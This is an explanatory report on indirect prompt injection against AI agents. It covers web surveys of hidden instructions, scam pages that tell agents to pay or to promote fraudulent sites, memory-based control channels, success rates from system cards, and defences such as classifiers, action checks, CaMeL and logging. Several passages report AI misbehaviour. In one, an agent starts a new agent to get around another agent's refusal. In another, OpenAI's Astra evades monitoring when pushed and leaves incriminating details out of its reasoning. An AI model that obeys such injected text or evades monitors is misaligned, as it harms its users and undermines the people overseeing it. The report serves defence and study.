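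Google reached a similar conclusion without counting. It mostly saw harmless pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business or to keep AI readers away. It also found a few instructions meant to steal data and some that would delete the files on a user's computer. Even these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

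Khodayari and colleagues found that hidden instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and concentrated on those ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. An agent that mostly visits well-known sites should therefore meet fewer of them than average. Rates were high even on some popular job-listing and shopping sites, probably because a changed ranking or recommendation there can be worth money. In 48 cases, someone had tried to promote a job candidate to software that screens applicants.

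### Owners who address AI readers on purpose

Site owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Visitors can ignore the file, and AI agents sometimes do, so some owners have begun to put instructions where a model might read them. In the collection that Khodayari and colleagues studied, 2,141 instructions on 1,501 sites concern personal information, while 2,051 instructions on only 357 sites concern copyright. The smaller number of sites suggests that larger publishers wrote many of the copyright notices.

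Other site owners want to detect AI agents. In 2,499 cases, they ask any AI system to include a certain phrase in its reply. An employer can use this to spot job applications that an agent wrote. Another 598 instructions, on just 18 sites, are honeypots, meant to make an agent reveal itself by doing something such as contacting an outside address. Security researchers use similar traps to study automated attacks.

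Google also found site owners who didn't object to AI summaries but wanted them to include useful context. It considers this benign, but notes that the same method could add false information or send readers to another site. Deterrence can also be hard to distinguish from an attack. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The owner may see this as a fair response to scraping, but it could waste the time and money of someone who only wanted a summary.

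An agent that follows polite requests in web pages will be easier to trick with hostile ones, because both arrive in the same way. Treating none of these requests as commands is safer, but it means ignoring some site owners' reasonable wishes. Khodayari and colleagues suggest a better standard for machine-readable access rules. This seems more promising, because ordinary software could apply the rules before a model reads the page.

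Separate files bring their own risks. Some site owners publish a file called llms.txt with guidance for language models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 domains where these files referred to unclaimed names. A criminal could claim such a name and, without changing the page, supply harmful code to agents that follow the owner's guidance.

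### Attempts to make money

Security companies' reports contain more serious cases than the broad surveys, partly because the companies search for malicious sites. Unit 42 describes 13 cases. In one, which it first reported in December 2025, a page advertising military glasses at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Other cases were attempts to get agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or recommend a copy of a betting site. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such text fooling an advertisement checker in actual use.

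According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Sewani published a list of ten cases in the same week as Google's survey. Several seem less serious than the report suggests. One page contains instructions for AI systems not to answer questions about it and to write a poem about corn instead, which Sewani classifies as a denial-of-service attack. Another contains an instruction to add the word "cows" to summaries. A third contains a comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label might be a disguise in case someone inspects the code, but it seems more likely that the comment is a joke.

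Sewani also argues that identical wording on several sites points to organised tools rather than isolated experiments. The larger collection also contains much repeated wording, but Khodayari and colleagues say their data don't show coordination. People copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from one another, so repetition is weak evidence of a criminal group.

Zscaler, which found the payment scam Mascellino reported in July, has better evidence of an organised operation. Its account describes a website with fake documentation for a programming library. In hidden text, the operator told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The operator also filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help would find it. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each serving as bait to lead agents to a similar website that contained the instructions.

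One of those ten websites was the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had described in March as a separate case. Unit 42 and Sewani also both describe the same page asking for $5,000 through PayPal. Adding up the cases in the three reports would therefore count some of them twice, and there are probably fewer people behind them than distinct cases.

Zscaler's second case was a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden text identifying it as the official site and instructing models to put it first in their answers. The aim was apparently to get assistants to send users to a fraudulent page, so the eventual victim would be the user rather than the agent.

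Criminals have also begun to sell tools for this purpose. Underhill's August 2026 report relays July research by Proofpoint, another security company, which saw such tools advertised on underground forums and described the methods as "still experimental". Subscriptions started at about $150 a month, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). The advertisements show that sellers expect a market, but not that the tools work, since sellers on criminal forums have reason to exaggerate.

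### Whether any agent obeyed

Surveys of web pages count instructions without observing the agents that read them, and none of these reports identifies a real agent that followed an instruction and harmed its user. Zscaler found that the scam's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but thinks they may have come from earlier scams because they were larger than the sum requested on the page.

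Laboratory tests give some idea of the risk. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each page in four formats. In 5,200 runs, the models followed the injected instruction 81 times, or 1.6 per cent. The two commercial models whose internals are secret, GPT-5.4 and one from ByteDance, did so in five of their 800 runs. Small models did so most often, in 8 per cent of runs where they received the page as plain text.

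Overall, the models followed the hidden instructions 3.9 per cent of the time when they received plain text and 1.1 per cent when they received the page's code, probably because the code shows that the text was hidden. But about a fifth of the runs with the code ended in an error because many pages were too long for some models, so part of the apparent safety came from failure to do the task. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's answer doesn't prove that the agent resisted.

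The plain-text figure may also understate how often models obey instructions they receive. Reducing a page to plain text normally removes headers and programmers' comments, where many of the instructions were, so in some runs the instruction may never have reached the model. A real agent whose fetcher discards those parts would miss them too, so many of the instructions on the web are probably never read by an AI.

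Zscaler tested its two cases on 26 models. In the first test, it gave an agent a payment tool with no spending limit, in an environment without real money. Agents using two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash paid for the fake licence. Those four models are 15 per cent of the total, well above the rate in the summary tests. The scam presented the payment as a step in solving the user's problem, whereas most of the instructions in the larger collection tell the model to abandon its task. Defences that look only for such instructions might miss this kind of scam.

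In the second test, no model accepted the fake DeBank site when it could compare it with the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when given other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. The results show only what could happen to an agent set up in this way, although Zscaler says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". A spending limit or a request for the user's approval would have protected against the first scam whichever model the agent used.

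### How many are control channels

The surveys provide the least data on the places where strangers most often write. Common Crawl includes forums, blogs and some comment sections, but it leaves out most of Facebook, X and LinkedIn, which require a login or block crawlers. Google left social media for a separate study. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 78.4 per cent of the instructions were in a site's own content, 20.1 per cent were in material hosted on someone else's platform, such as job listings, and only 1.4 per cent, a little over 200 instructions, were in users' contributions such as comments.

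The archive contains few of the sites where people comment most, and the rate can be very different on those sites, so it can't show that comments are a minor risk. On Moltbook, for example, the most careful count put serious attacks at 1.48 per cent of posts. A moderator on a large social network can't use the archive's rate or Moltbook's to estimate the rate on their own site.

None of the surveys classified its finds as control channels or single injections. Judging by the purposes and examples they describe, nearly all are single injections. These are meant to produce nonsense, a favourable review or a payment, and their effect would end with that task. None of the reports describes web page text that told an agent to save an instruction for later sessions or to keep returning for new orders. The honeypots are closest in form, since some make an agent contact an outside address, but they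 do so to identify the agent, which takes only one visit.

The instructions also tend to stay in place. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained an injection, as did 93.1 per cent of those with a copy from three months earlier. The researchers describe most of the text as static, whereas an operator giving new orders would have to change it.

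This evidence is weaker than it looks because the archive check recorded only whether a page contained an injection, not whether its wording had changed. The check also started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it left out pages that an operator had used briefly and then cleaned. Researchers could test this better by comparing the exact text of successive copies in the same archive, though they would still miss injections that appeared and disappeared between two copies.

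The phrase search is also limited because it looks for the language of a first injection, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions. Once an agent has a stored instruction to return to a page, later orders don't need that language. In Johann Rehberger's demonstration with ChatGPT, for example, the agent already had a reason to read the next GitHub issue and act on it. A page of such orders could look like an ordinary task list and match none of the 3,963 phrases.

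## Detecting an agent that is being steered

An agent's actions may show that someone else is directing it, even when the order it received reads like an ordinary task list. The agent's owner can look for steering in the text the agent reads, the actions it takes and whatever it stores for later. The owner can detect steering more easily than someone scanning the open web, who sees only the page and can't compare it with the user's request and the agent's response.

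### Classifiers on incoming text

A classifier is a trained program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to contain an injected instruction. It runs after the fetcher has downloaded a page and before the agent's model acts on it. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software can remove the text, warn the model, ask the user or stop the task. A lower threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more harmless work.

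Anthropic pairs its browser agent with classifiers that look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive page elements. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains how Google keeps such classifiers up to date. When someone discovers a new attack, Google generates many variants of it, retrains the classifiers on some and tests them on the rest. In urgent cases, staff can first block a specific text pattern through a central set of rules, which is quicker than retraining but presumably stops little beyond the attack that prompted it.

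Classifiers should do best with text that is plainly out of place, such as a command to email private files in a page about rubbish collection. Instructions that fit the page's purpose are harder to detect. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that outside text sometimes has to change an agent's behaviour, as the documentation for a tool does. A classifier therefore can't treat every outside instruction as an attack. The fake programming documentation that Zscaler found, which told agents to buy a licence key, could easily pass for real documentation.

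The model may also recognise an injection without help. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test on agents that Saxton runs at home. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI readers, then asked the agents about the bins in three different ways. The software that extracted the page's text dropped two of the instructions and passed on the other four as ordinary text. All three answers were correct and listed the four instructions as untrusted. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents and found none. That check is worth copying because an agent can warn about an instruction and still follow it. The test used only one page and fairly blatant instructions, so it shows little about how agents would handle a more careful attacker.

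### Injection rates in late 2026

A success rate means little without the number of attempts, the attacker's skill and the safeguards in use. Anthropic gives all three in its 1 September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a model.

One set of results comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security company, built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. For the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it against the new ones. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks that people had developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

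| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | No result |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% | No result |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
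| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

The coding and computer-use tests use a safeguard that Anthropic calls a "probe", which checks what tools return before the model acts on it. The browsing test adds a second classifier that can block the agent's actions.

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. So the probes help a good deal against someone who gets a few tries, but very little against someone who gets 200. Anthropic considers 200 attempts unusually generous, because real attackers typically can't practise on the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make discovery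 more likely. However, repeated attempts make discovery more likely only if somebody looks at the alerts. Anthropic's injection results don't include how often the probes flag harmless text, so they don't show how much work the probes would interrupt.

The coding results also depend on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives any request that a separate classifier suspects of involving hacking. All of the stronger coding attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that the newer model, Fable 5.1, answered itself. The safeguard against hacking had apparently made the agent easier to attack, and an owner who checked only Fable 5.1's record would have missed this.

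In Anthropic's published comparison on Gray Swan's benchmark, the best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts. Most of the others scored between 24 and 53 per cent. The comparison omits models that the competitions had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. The other companies' models may also have had extra safeguards switched on, which would have improved their scores.

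Scores can soon be out of date even if the model hasn't changed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model. By then Anthropic's results included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and also counted answers from the older models that take over some requests.

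OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 99.79 per cent of indirect injections failed, up from 96.23 per cent for the previous model. These figures are averages per query and don't measure how often injections succeed after repeated attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such figures describe OpenAI's test environments and not the chance of a real breach.

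OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so an attacker with a different style might succeed more often. But GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, it succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13 per cent.

Less evidence is available for Google's models. In mid-2026 VentureBeat found no published injection benchmark for the Gemini 3 models. Gavish says that Google simulates attacks with each defence switched on and off, which is a sensible way to measure a defence, but gives no rates. PromptArmor, a security company, reports that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeeded against models from every major provider, and says it is the only known benchmark to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable,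 but its result is a reason not to treat a perfect score on other benchmarks as proof of safety.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr and colleagues in October 2025, found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences it examined. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false reassurance. Its own coding results are an example. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test failed. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker was succeeding in more than half its attempts against a product that relied partly on the later Opus 4.8. The models and tests differed, but the attacker had probably improved more than the models had weakened.

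### What repetition does to a low success rate

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 per cent success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. Simple arithmetic explains why. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

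1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At the 0.21 per cent that OpenAI reports for Astra, it is about 19 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate against that older model of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The measured rates are lower probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. An attacker soon succeeds in the easy ones, and further attempts mostly fail in the hard ones. The formula for independent attempts therefore tends to overstate the danger when p, the success rate per attempt, is an average over many scenarios.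 However, an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than one who repeats fixed attacks.

Many agents may read the same public post, so an attacker doesn't need many attempts against any one of them. If 10,000 agents read a post that works 0.1 per cent of the time, ten will obey on average. The actual number could be very different, because many agents run on the same model and a post might work on nearly all of those agents or on none.

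A control channel requires the attacker to give more than one order. If every order must succeed as a new injection, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance, the agent will obey two in a row only once in 10,000 tries. But if the first order leads the agent to store an instruction to return to the channel, later orders no longer have to overcome the same resistance. Defenders therefore gain most by preventing the agent from storing that instruction, even if they can't stop every injection from having some effect.

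### Checks on what the agent does

An injection matters mainly because of what the agent does next. Ordinary software can intercept a tool call before it runs and compare it with what the user asked for, using either a fixed rule or a second model that assesses whether the call serves the user's request. When a user asks for a summary of a Reddit thread and the assistant tries to open Gmail, as Comet did in Brave's demonstration, the mismatch is fairly obvious. The check doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the instruction or whether it arrived in a comment or a picture.

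Anthropic's auto mode combines both approaches, using probes to inspect incoming text and a classifier to inspect outgoing actions. The combination reduced successful browsing attacks from 29 in 1,100 attempts to none. If the attempts were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.3 per cent. The attacks were also developed against an older model rather than auto mode, so an attacker who could practise on auto mode might sometimes get through.

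Action checks miss attacks whose harmful step looks like part of the job. Someone who asks an agent to fix a software error might want it to pay $3 for a licence, so Zscaler's fake documentation could pass both this check and the first one. Action checks also miss injections that only change what the agent tells its user, such as one that puts a fraudulent site at the top of a list of recommendations.

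Some actions are also hard to judge in isolation. A rule for a tool that sends email is easy to write because the software can check the recipient and the message. An agent that operates a screen issues clicks and keystrokes instead. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls rules at that level difficult to write and brittle, because a click at a given point on the screen could open a photograph or confirm a payment.

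When several agents work together, a check that compares an agent's actions with the user's request may use the wrong request. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which one agent asked another to review some code. The second agent refused because the instruction had not come from the user. The first agent then reasoned that an instruction in a new agent's opening prompt might count as the user's, so it started a new agent. Such behaviour appeared in less than 0.01 per cent of the responses Anthropic monitored, and no attacker was involved. Still, the case suggests that software outside the agents should keep the record of what the user asked for.

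Rules can also limit which actions may follow one another. Google's policies for Workspace include rules on combining tools and requests for the user's confirmation. Saxton has a stricter rule, under which only one part of the system, with read-only tools, may read web pages. If any other part reads one, a small program blocks everything that part tries to write, send or run until the task ends. Saxton welcomes the model's good behaviour in the bin-collection test but would not rely on it, because a control can't depend on the model choosing to refuse.

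A rule like this would have prevented much of what went wrong in the earlier demonstrations. ChatGPT could not have saved Johann Rehberger's instruction to its memory after reading the GitHub issue, and Comet could not have posted its user's login code on Reddit. But GitHub's Copilot Agent could not work under the rule, because it has to read an issue and then write code.

### Limits on where an agent may connect

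An owner can also limit an agent to a list of approved sites. This works well against a dedicated control server, like those that HiddenLayer and Rehberger used with OpenClaw, because an agent rarely needs to contact an unknown server, but it works poorly against public content on sites the agent needs. For example, Aonan Guan's attack on Copilot Agent sent stolen keys out through GitHub itself.

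The defender of an agent has an advantage over the defender of an office network, because the agent's fetcher has access to the full address of a page before it encrypts anything. The fetcher can therefore allow one GitHub project and refuse another, or allow reading and refuse posting. The defender loses this advantage if the agent can run arbitrary commands, because a command can connect directly without using the fetcher.

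The pattern of an agent's visits can also be a sign of steering. HiddenLayer's OpenClaw agent checked for new tasks every 30 minutes. Repeated requests for a page unrelated to the user's work are worth investigating, though regular visits to Moltbook are normal.

### Logs of prompts and tool calls

Investigators who have no malware to analyze need a log of what the agent read and did. A useful log would include the user's request, the text and images of each page as the model received them, every tool call and its result, and every change to memory. An investigator could then start from a suspicious action and work back to the content that came before it.

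Logs can prevent the first bad action only if someone or something reads them in time. OpenAI automatically monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. Its internal system can alert staff who can stop the work. The monitoring is meant to detect misalignment, but an agent following a stranger's orders may look much like one that has acquired its own aims, so the same system could plausibly catch some injections.

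These monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Astra also sometimes evaded monitoring when testers pushed it to. Records of an agent's actions are therefore a safer basis for an investigation than its written reasoning. Owners have to protect these records from theft, since a full log of an agent that reads email contains the email.

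### Changes to memory and settings

Settings files are the easiest part of an agent to watch. Software can compute a short fingerprint of each file, store it where the agent can't change it, and check the file against it at every launch. If the fingerprint has changed and nobody approved an edit, the software can raise an alarm or restore the old version. This check would have caught HiddenLayer's addition to OpenClaw's standing tasks, however it was worded. It would also have caught the changes made by malicious ClawHub skills that rewrote agents' descriptions of themselves.

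The agent's settings may also contain its defences. Saxton's blocking program works only if the settings tell the agent's software to run it, and more than one file can contain such instructions. Saxton therefore replays a set of sample tool calls after any change to the settings, to check that the program still blocks the right ones and allows the rest.

Memory is harder to check because the agent is supposed to change it. A fingerprint check would trigger an alarm even when the agent saved a harmless note, such as the user's preference for trains over planes. Software can instead record which session created each note and whether the agent had read outside material beforehand. Notes that tell the agent to do something, such as visiting a page at the start of each conversation, deserve more suspicion than notes that only record a fact. Rehberger recommended asking the user to approve new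 memories. Asking only about standing instructions saved after the agent read outside material would be less tiresome.

Even a perfect check of the agent's own files would miss instructions stored elsewhere. About half of the persistent attacks that Brodt and colleagues catalogued used emails, documents or calendar entries. The check would also miss anything a model had learned in training, which may be how OpenAI's agents found DseWiki.

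### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Earlier that year, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich had published *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which describes CaMeL, a system designed to work around this weakness in models rather than remove it.

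CaMeL divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software:

1. The first model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a short program that lists the steps of the task.
2. The second model reads the web pages, emails and documents. It has no tools, and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or an address, for the program to use.
3. The ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from and applies security rules before every tool call.

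Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's email address on a web page and send the supplier an order, but a comment on the page tells the agent to send the user's passwords as well. In CaMeL, one model writes the program before a second model reads the page. Even if the comment fools the second model, that model can't add a step to the program. The comment could still supply a false address for the supplier, so CaMeL tracks the source of each value. A rule can then require the user's approval before the agent sends anything sensitive to an address from an untrusted page.

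CaMeL's security guarantees moderately reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email and booking travel, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with these guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Someone also has to write the security rules, and users may stop reading approval requests if they see too many.

CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, so a page can still make the agent give its user a false summary. CaMeL also needs a plan that doesn't depend much on instructions in the material the agent reads. That is reasonable for comparing suppliers, but not for working through whatever bug reports arrive. For the same reason, CaMeL would stop a stranger's page from adding a daily visit to the plan, but would not help much on a site like Moltbook, where the owner has asked the agent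 to respond to what it finds.

Microsoft has developed a related approach called FIDES, which PYMNTS lists among the company's defences. It labels data by how far the agent may trust it and who may see it, and software uses the labels to decide which actions to allow. Saxton's rule is a cruder version of the same idea. It has only one label, for anything that has read a web page, so it blocks useful actions along with harmful ones.

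### Whether VADER's approach carries over

VADER, the Georgia Tech tool, searched for dead drops with decoding methods extracted from malware. An agent contains no decoder to extract, so capturing one hijacked agent doesn't automatically give a defender a way to search for the attacker's other posts.

The wording of a captured order can partly replace the decoder as a clue. Searching for known text finds copies, since most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were variations on a few dozen wordings. But wording is a much less durable clue than a recipe from VADER, because someone writing to agents can rephrase the message, while a malware author who changes a decoder has to get the new version onto infected machines.

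The absence of a code also helps the defender, because if one model can read an order, another usually can too. A platform or an agent's owner could give a suspicious post to a model with no tools and ask what instructions it contains, without first capturing the agent. There is some evidence that injections carry over between models, as Gray Swan found enough that do to fill its benchmark. Checking is easier, because the model only has to recognise the instruction, not obey it. The model can still make mistakes, and the text might mislead it, but without tools it can do little harm beyond giving a wrong verdict.

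Images with altered pixels are the main exception, because a different model might process them as ordinary pictures. Text that appears when a product shrinks an image is less of a problem, because another model can read it if the defender shrinks the image the same way.

VADER also ran malware on invented data to see what it would do. Defenders can similarly give an isolated copy of the agent the same task with and without the suspicious text, and compare its actions. A consistent difference would be good evidence that the text steers the agent, but finding none would be weak evidence that the text is harmless, because a model may follow it only occasionally.

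A checking model would struggle most with orders that make sense only to an agent with a stored instruction to follow them. If the owner finds that instruction in the agent's memory, it would be the best lead to the page containing the orders.

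## Taking the channel down

No single party can shut down the whole channel after investigators find the page containing an agent's orders. The host platform controls the page, the agent's developer controls the product, and the organisation running the agent controls its machine and passwords. A court can compel any of them to act, but only within its jurisdiction.

### What each party can do

| Who acts | Measure | What can survive it | Cost to legitimate users |
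|---|---|---|---|
| Host platform | Delete the post | Stored instructions, cached copies, other pages | Small, unless the post was harmless |
| Host platform | Suspend the account | The same, plus posts from the operator's other accounts | Loss of everything else in the account, which may belong to a hacking victim |
| Agent's developer | Patch the product or restrict browsing | Notes already in memory, versions that nobody updates | Everyone loses the restricted feature |
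| Agent's developer | Clear stored instructions | The post, which can compromise the agent again | Some people lose notes they wanted |
| Organisation running the agent | Stop it, change its credentials, restore its settings | The post, and data already stolen | Work stops, and other programs using the same credentials fail |
| Court or regulator | Order removal, or seize servers and domains | Anything outside its jurisdiction | Depends on how broad the order is |

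The organisation running the agent can usually act first, because it doesn't need anyone else's permission. It should stop the agent before changing any passwords or keys, since an agent that still follows an outsider's instructions could hand over the new ones. It should also check that the old credentials no longer work, because leaving one active can undo the clean-up, as it did at Cline.

Software can stop an agent without waiting for staff. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the work automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Both companies built these tools for their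 own models' misbehaviour, but similar tools could stop a hijacked agent long before the platform's staff had read a report about the post controlling it. False alarms would interrupt legitimate work.

If the product runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can protect many users at once with a patch. People who run an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own machines have to install the patch themselves. The patch may leave old notes in the agent's memory, so the developer would have to find those separately. Deleting every recent note would be safer, but users would lose preferences they had saved on purpose.

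Developers don't always agree that there is a flaw to patch. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a page and got it to run an attacker's code up to 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic said the product was working as designed. An organisation that disagrees has to set its own limits on the agent.

Courts and police have mostly acted against infrastructure that criminals control, such as the domains and servers of the four botnets that American investigators targeted in March 2026. They can't sensibly seize GitHub over one malicious issue, but a court can order the company to delete the issue and disclose what it knows about the account that posted it. Disclosure may be more useful than deletion, because an operator who stays anonymous can keep opening new accounts.

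Regulators can also restrict an AI model, which affects far more people, and an order aimed at some users can cut off all of them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (AP, 2026) reports that Anthropic said this forced it to take both models down for everyone. Fable 5 became widely available again at the end of the month, while Mythos 5 returned only for a group of approved American organisations. The government was concerned about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, not about injections in public posts. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate, as one would expect from the company affected.

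### Why deleting a post may not end control

A platform that deletes a post can't delete what an agent has already saved. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes how Claude's everyday assistant condensed recent conversations into a few paragraphs each day and added this summary to every new conversation. The assistant could also search the full conversation history. Paul investigated whether an attacker could steal personal information from this memory, not whether an attacker's instruction would survive in it. If one did survive, the user might have to clear both the summary and the original conversation.

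Copies elsewhere can also outlast the post. Some AI search services answer from cached pages for more than a day, and agents on Moltbook republished versions of the posts that Zenity Labs used in its test. The operator may already have prepared other pages, as the attackers behind the JDownloader malware did.

Deletion works much better when the operator needs to keep sending new orders. If Johann Rehberger's GitHub issues had been deleted, for example, ChatGPT would have had only an old note telling it to return to them. The platform should also prevent anyone from creating a new page at the same address, because a page there could make the note work again.

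After a page is deleted, the platform can still see which visitors keep requesting its address, much as police use a sinkhole to count infected machines. It could then warn the companies whose agents are still returning. This would require sharing some visitor data, so the platform would need to consider those visitors' privacy.

Removing posts does less to protect an agent that handles whatever strangers submit, like the GitHub agents that Aonan Guan attacked, because the attacker can post again from a different account. The project's owner could switch off the automated workflow, but people would then have to sort the contributions by hand.

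Deletion can also destroy evidence. If the agent's owner kept no log, the post may be the only record of what the agent read. Anyone reporting a post should save a copy first, and the platform should keep one where the public can't see it.

### What GitHub, X and Reddit prohibit

GitHub bans content that directly supports an unlawful attack or malware campaign that is causing technical harm, and lists managing command-and-control servers as an example. It also bans using its servers to attempt unauthorised access to any service, device, data or account. Its Acceptable Use Policies don't mention prompt injection, but an issue written to steal a project's keys would seem to break the second rule even if no agent obeyed it. GitHub's separate policy on AI tools covers projects for making banned media, such as violent extremist propaganda, so it is of little use against these channels. GitHub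 can delete content and suspend or close accounts, and users can appeal.

GitHub's ban on supporting attacks doesn't cover content that had a legitimate purpose before the abuse began. GitHub also allows tests that a company has authorised through a bug bounty programme, if they affect only that company. Researchers need these exceptions to publish and test examples. Banning all hidden text addressed to agents would do more harm, since many projects leave hidden markers for their own agents.

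X seems to be the only one of the three that names prompt injection in its rules. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that X's new terms forbid "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" (persuading a model to break its rules) when someone intends to override safety controls. The changes took effect on 15 January 2026, according to X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The reported wording fits attacks on X's own chatbot, Grok, quite well, but it is less clear whether it covers posts written to steer another company's agent.

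Reddit's Rule 8 prohibits interfering with the normal use of the site, and PiunikaWeb reports that Reddit banned a community about jailbreaking ChatGPT under it. In a later explanation of the rule, Reddit included AI agents among the "apps" that must register and identify themselves. This requirement helps people recognise agents that post, but an ordinary person can also write a comment that steers someone else's agent.

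Reddit's treatment of marketers is a better guide to how it would treat such a comment. 404 Media describes research in which 13 words from a site like Reddit could get AI agents to repeat spam fairly consistently. A single comment could affect the answers to a group of related questions. In another 404 Media article, a Reddit spokesperson said the company would treat this general kind of commercial manipulation as spam or content manipulation.

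Reddit has begun to act against marketing posts aimed at AI answers. In The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), Shanzila Ahmed, whose company gets brands mentioned in AI answers, says ChatGPT cited some of its posts within a day and Reddit has since removed some of them. But Reddit still relies heavily on volunteer moderators. A 13-word product recommendation may look the same whether a customer or a marketer wrote it, so stricter moderation would also remove honest advice.

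None of the three companies seems to have published how quickly it removes text aimed at AI agents, and GitHub's Acceptable Use Policies set no deadline for removal. The closest evidence comes from malware content that the Georgia Tech researchers reported to GitHub, which removed almost none of it. An organisation with a hijacked agent should therefore report the post but not wait for the platform to act.

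### Public identifiers and quiet fixes

Only some prompt injection flaws receive a CVE identifier. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot that involved the agent's ability to edit a settings file. Anthropic's connector for Git, the system programmers use to track code changes, has three CVEs, according to The Next Web. Microsoft issued one in June 2025 for EchoLeak, an injection flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant, even though it had fixed the problem on its own servers and customers had nothing to install.

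Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Guan for his Comment and Control findings, but none of them issued a CVE or an advisory. A company has even less reason to request a CVE when it considers the behaviour intended, as Anthropic did in the case Constantin describes.

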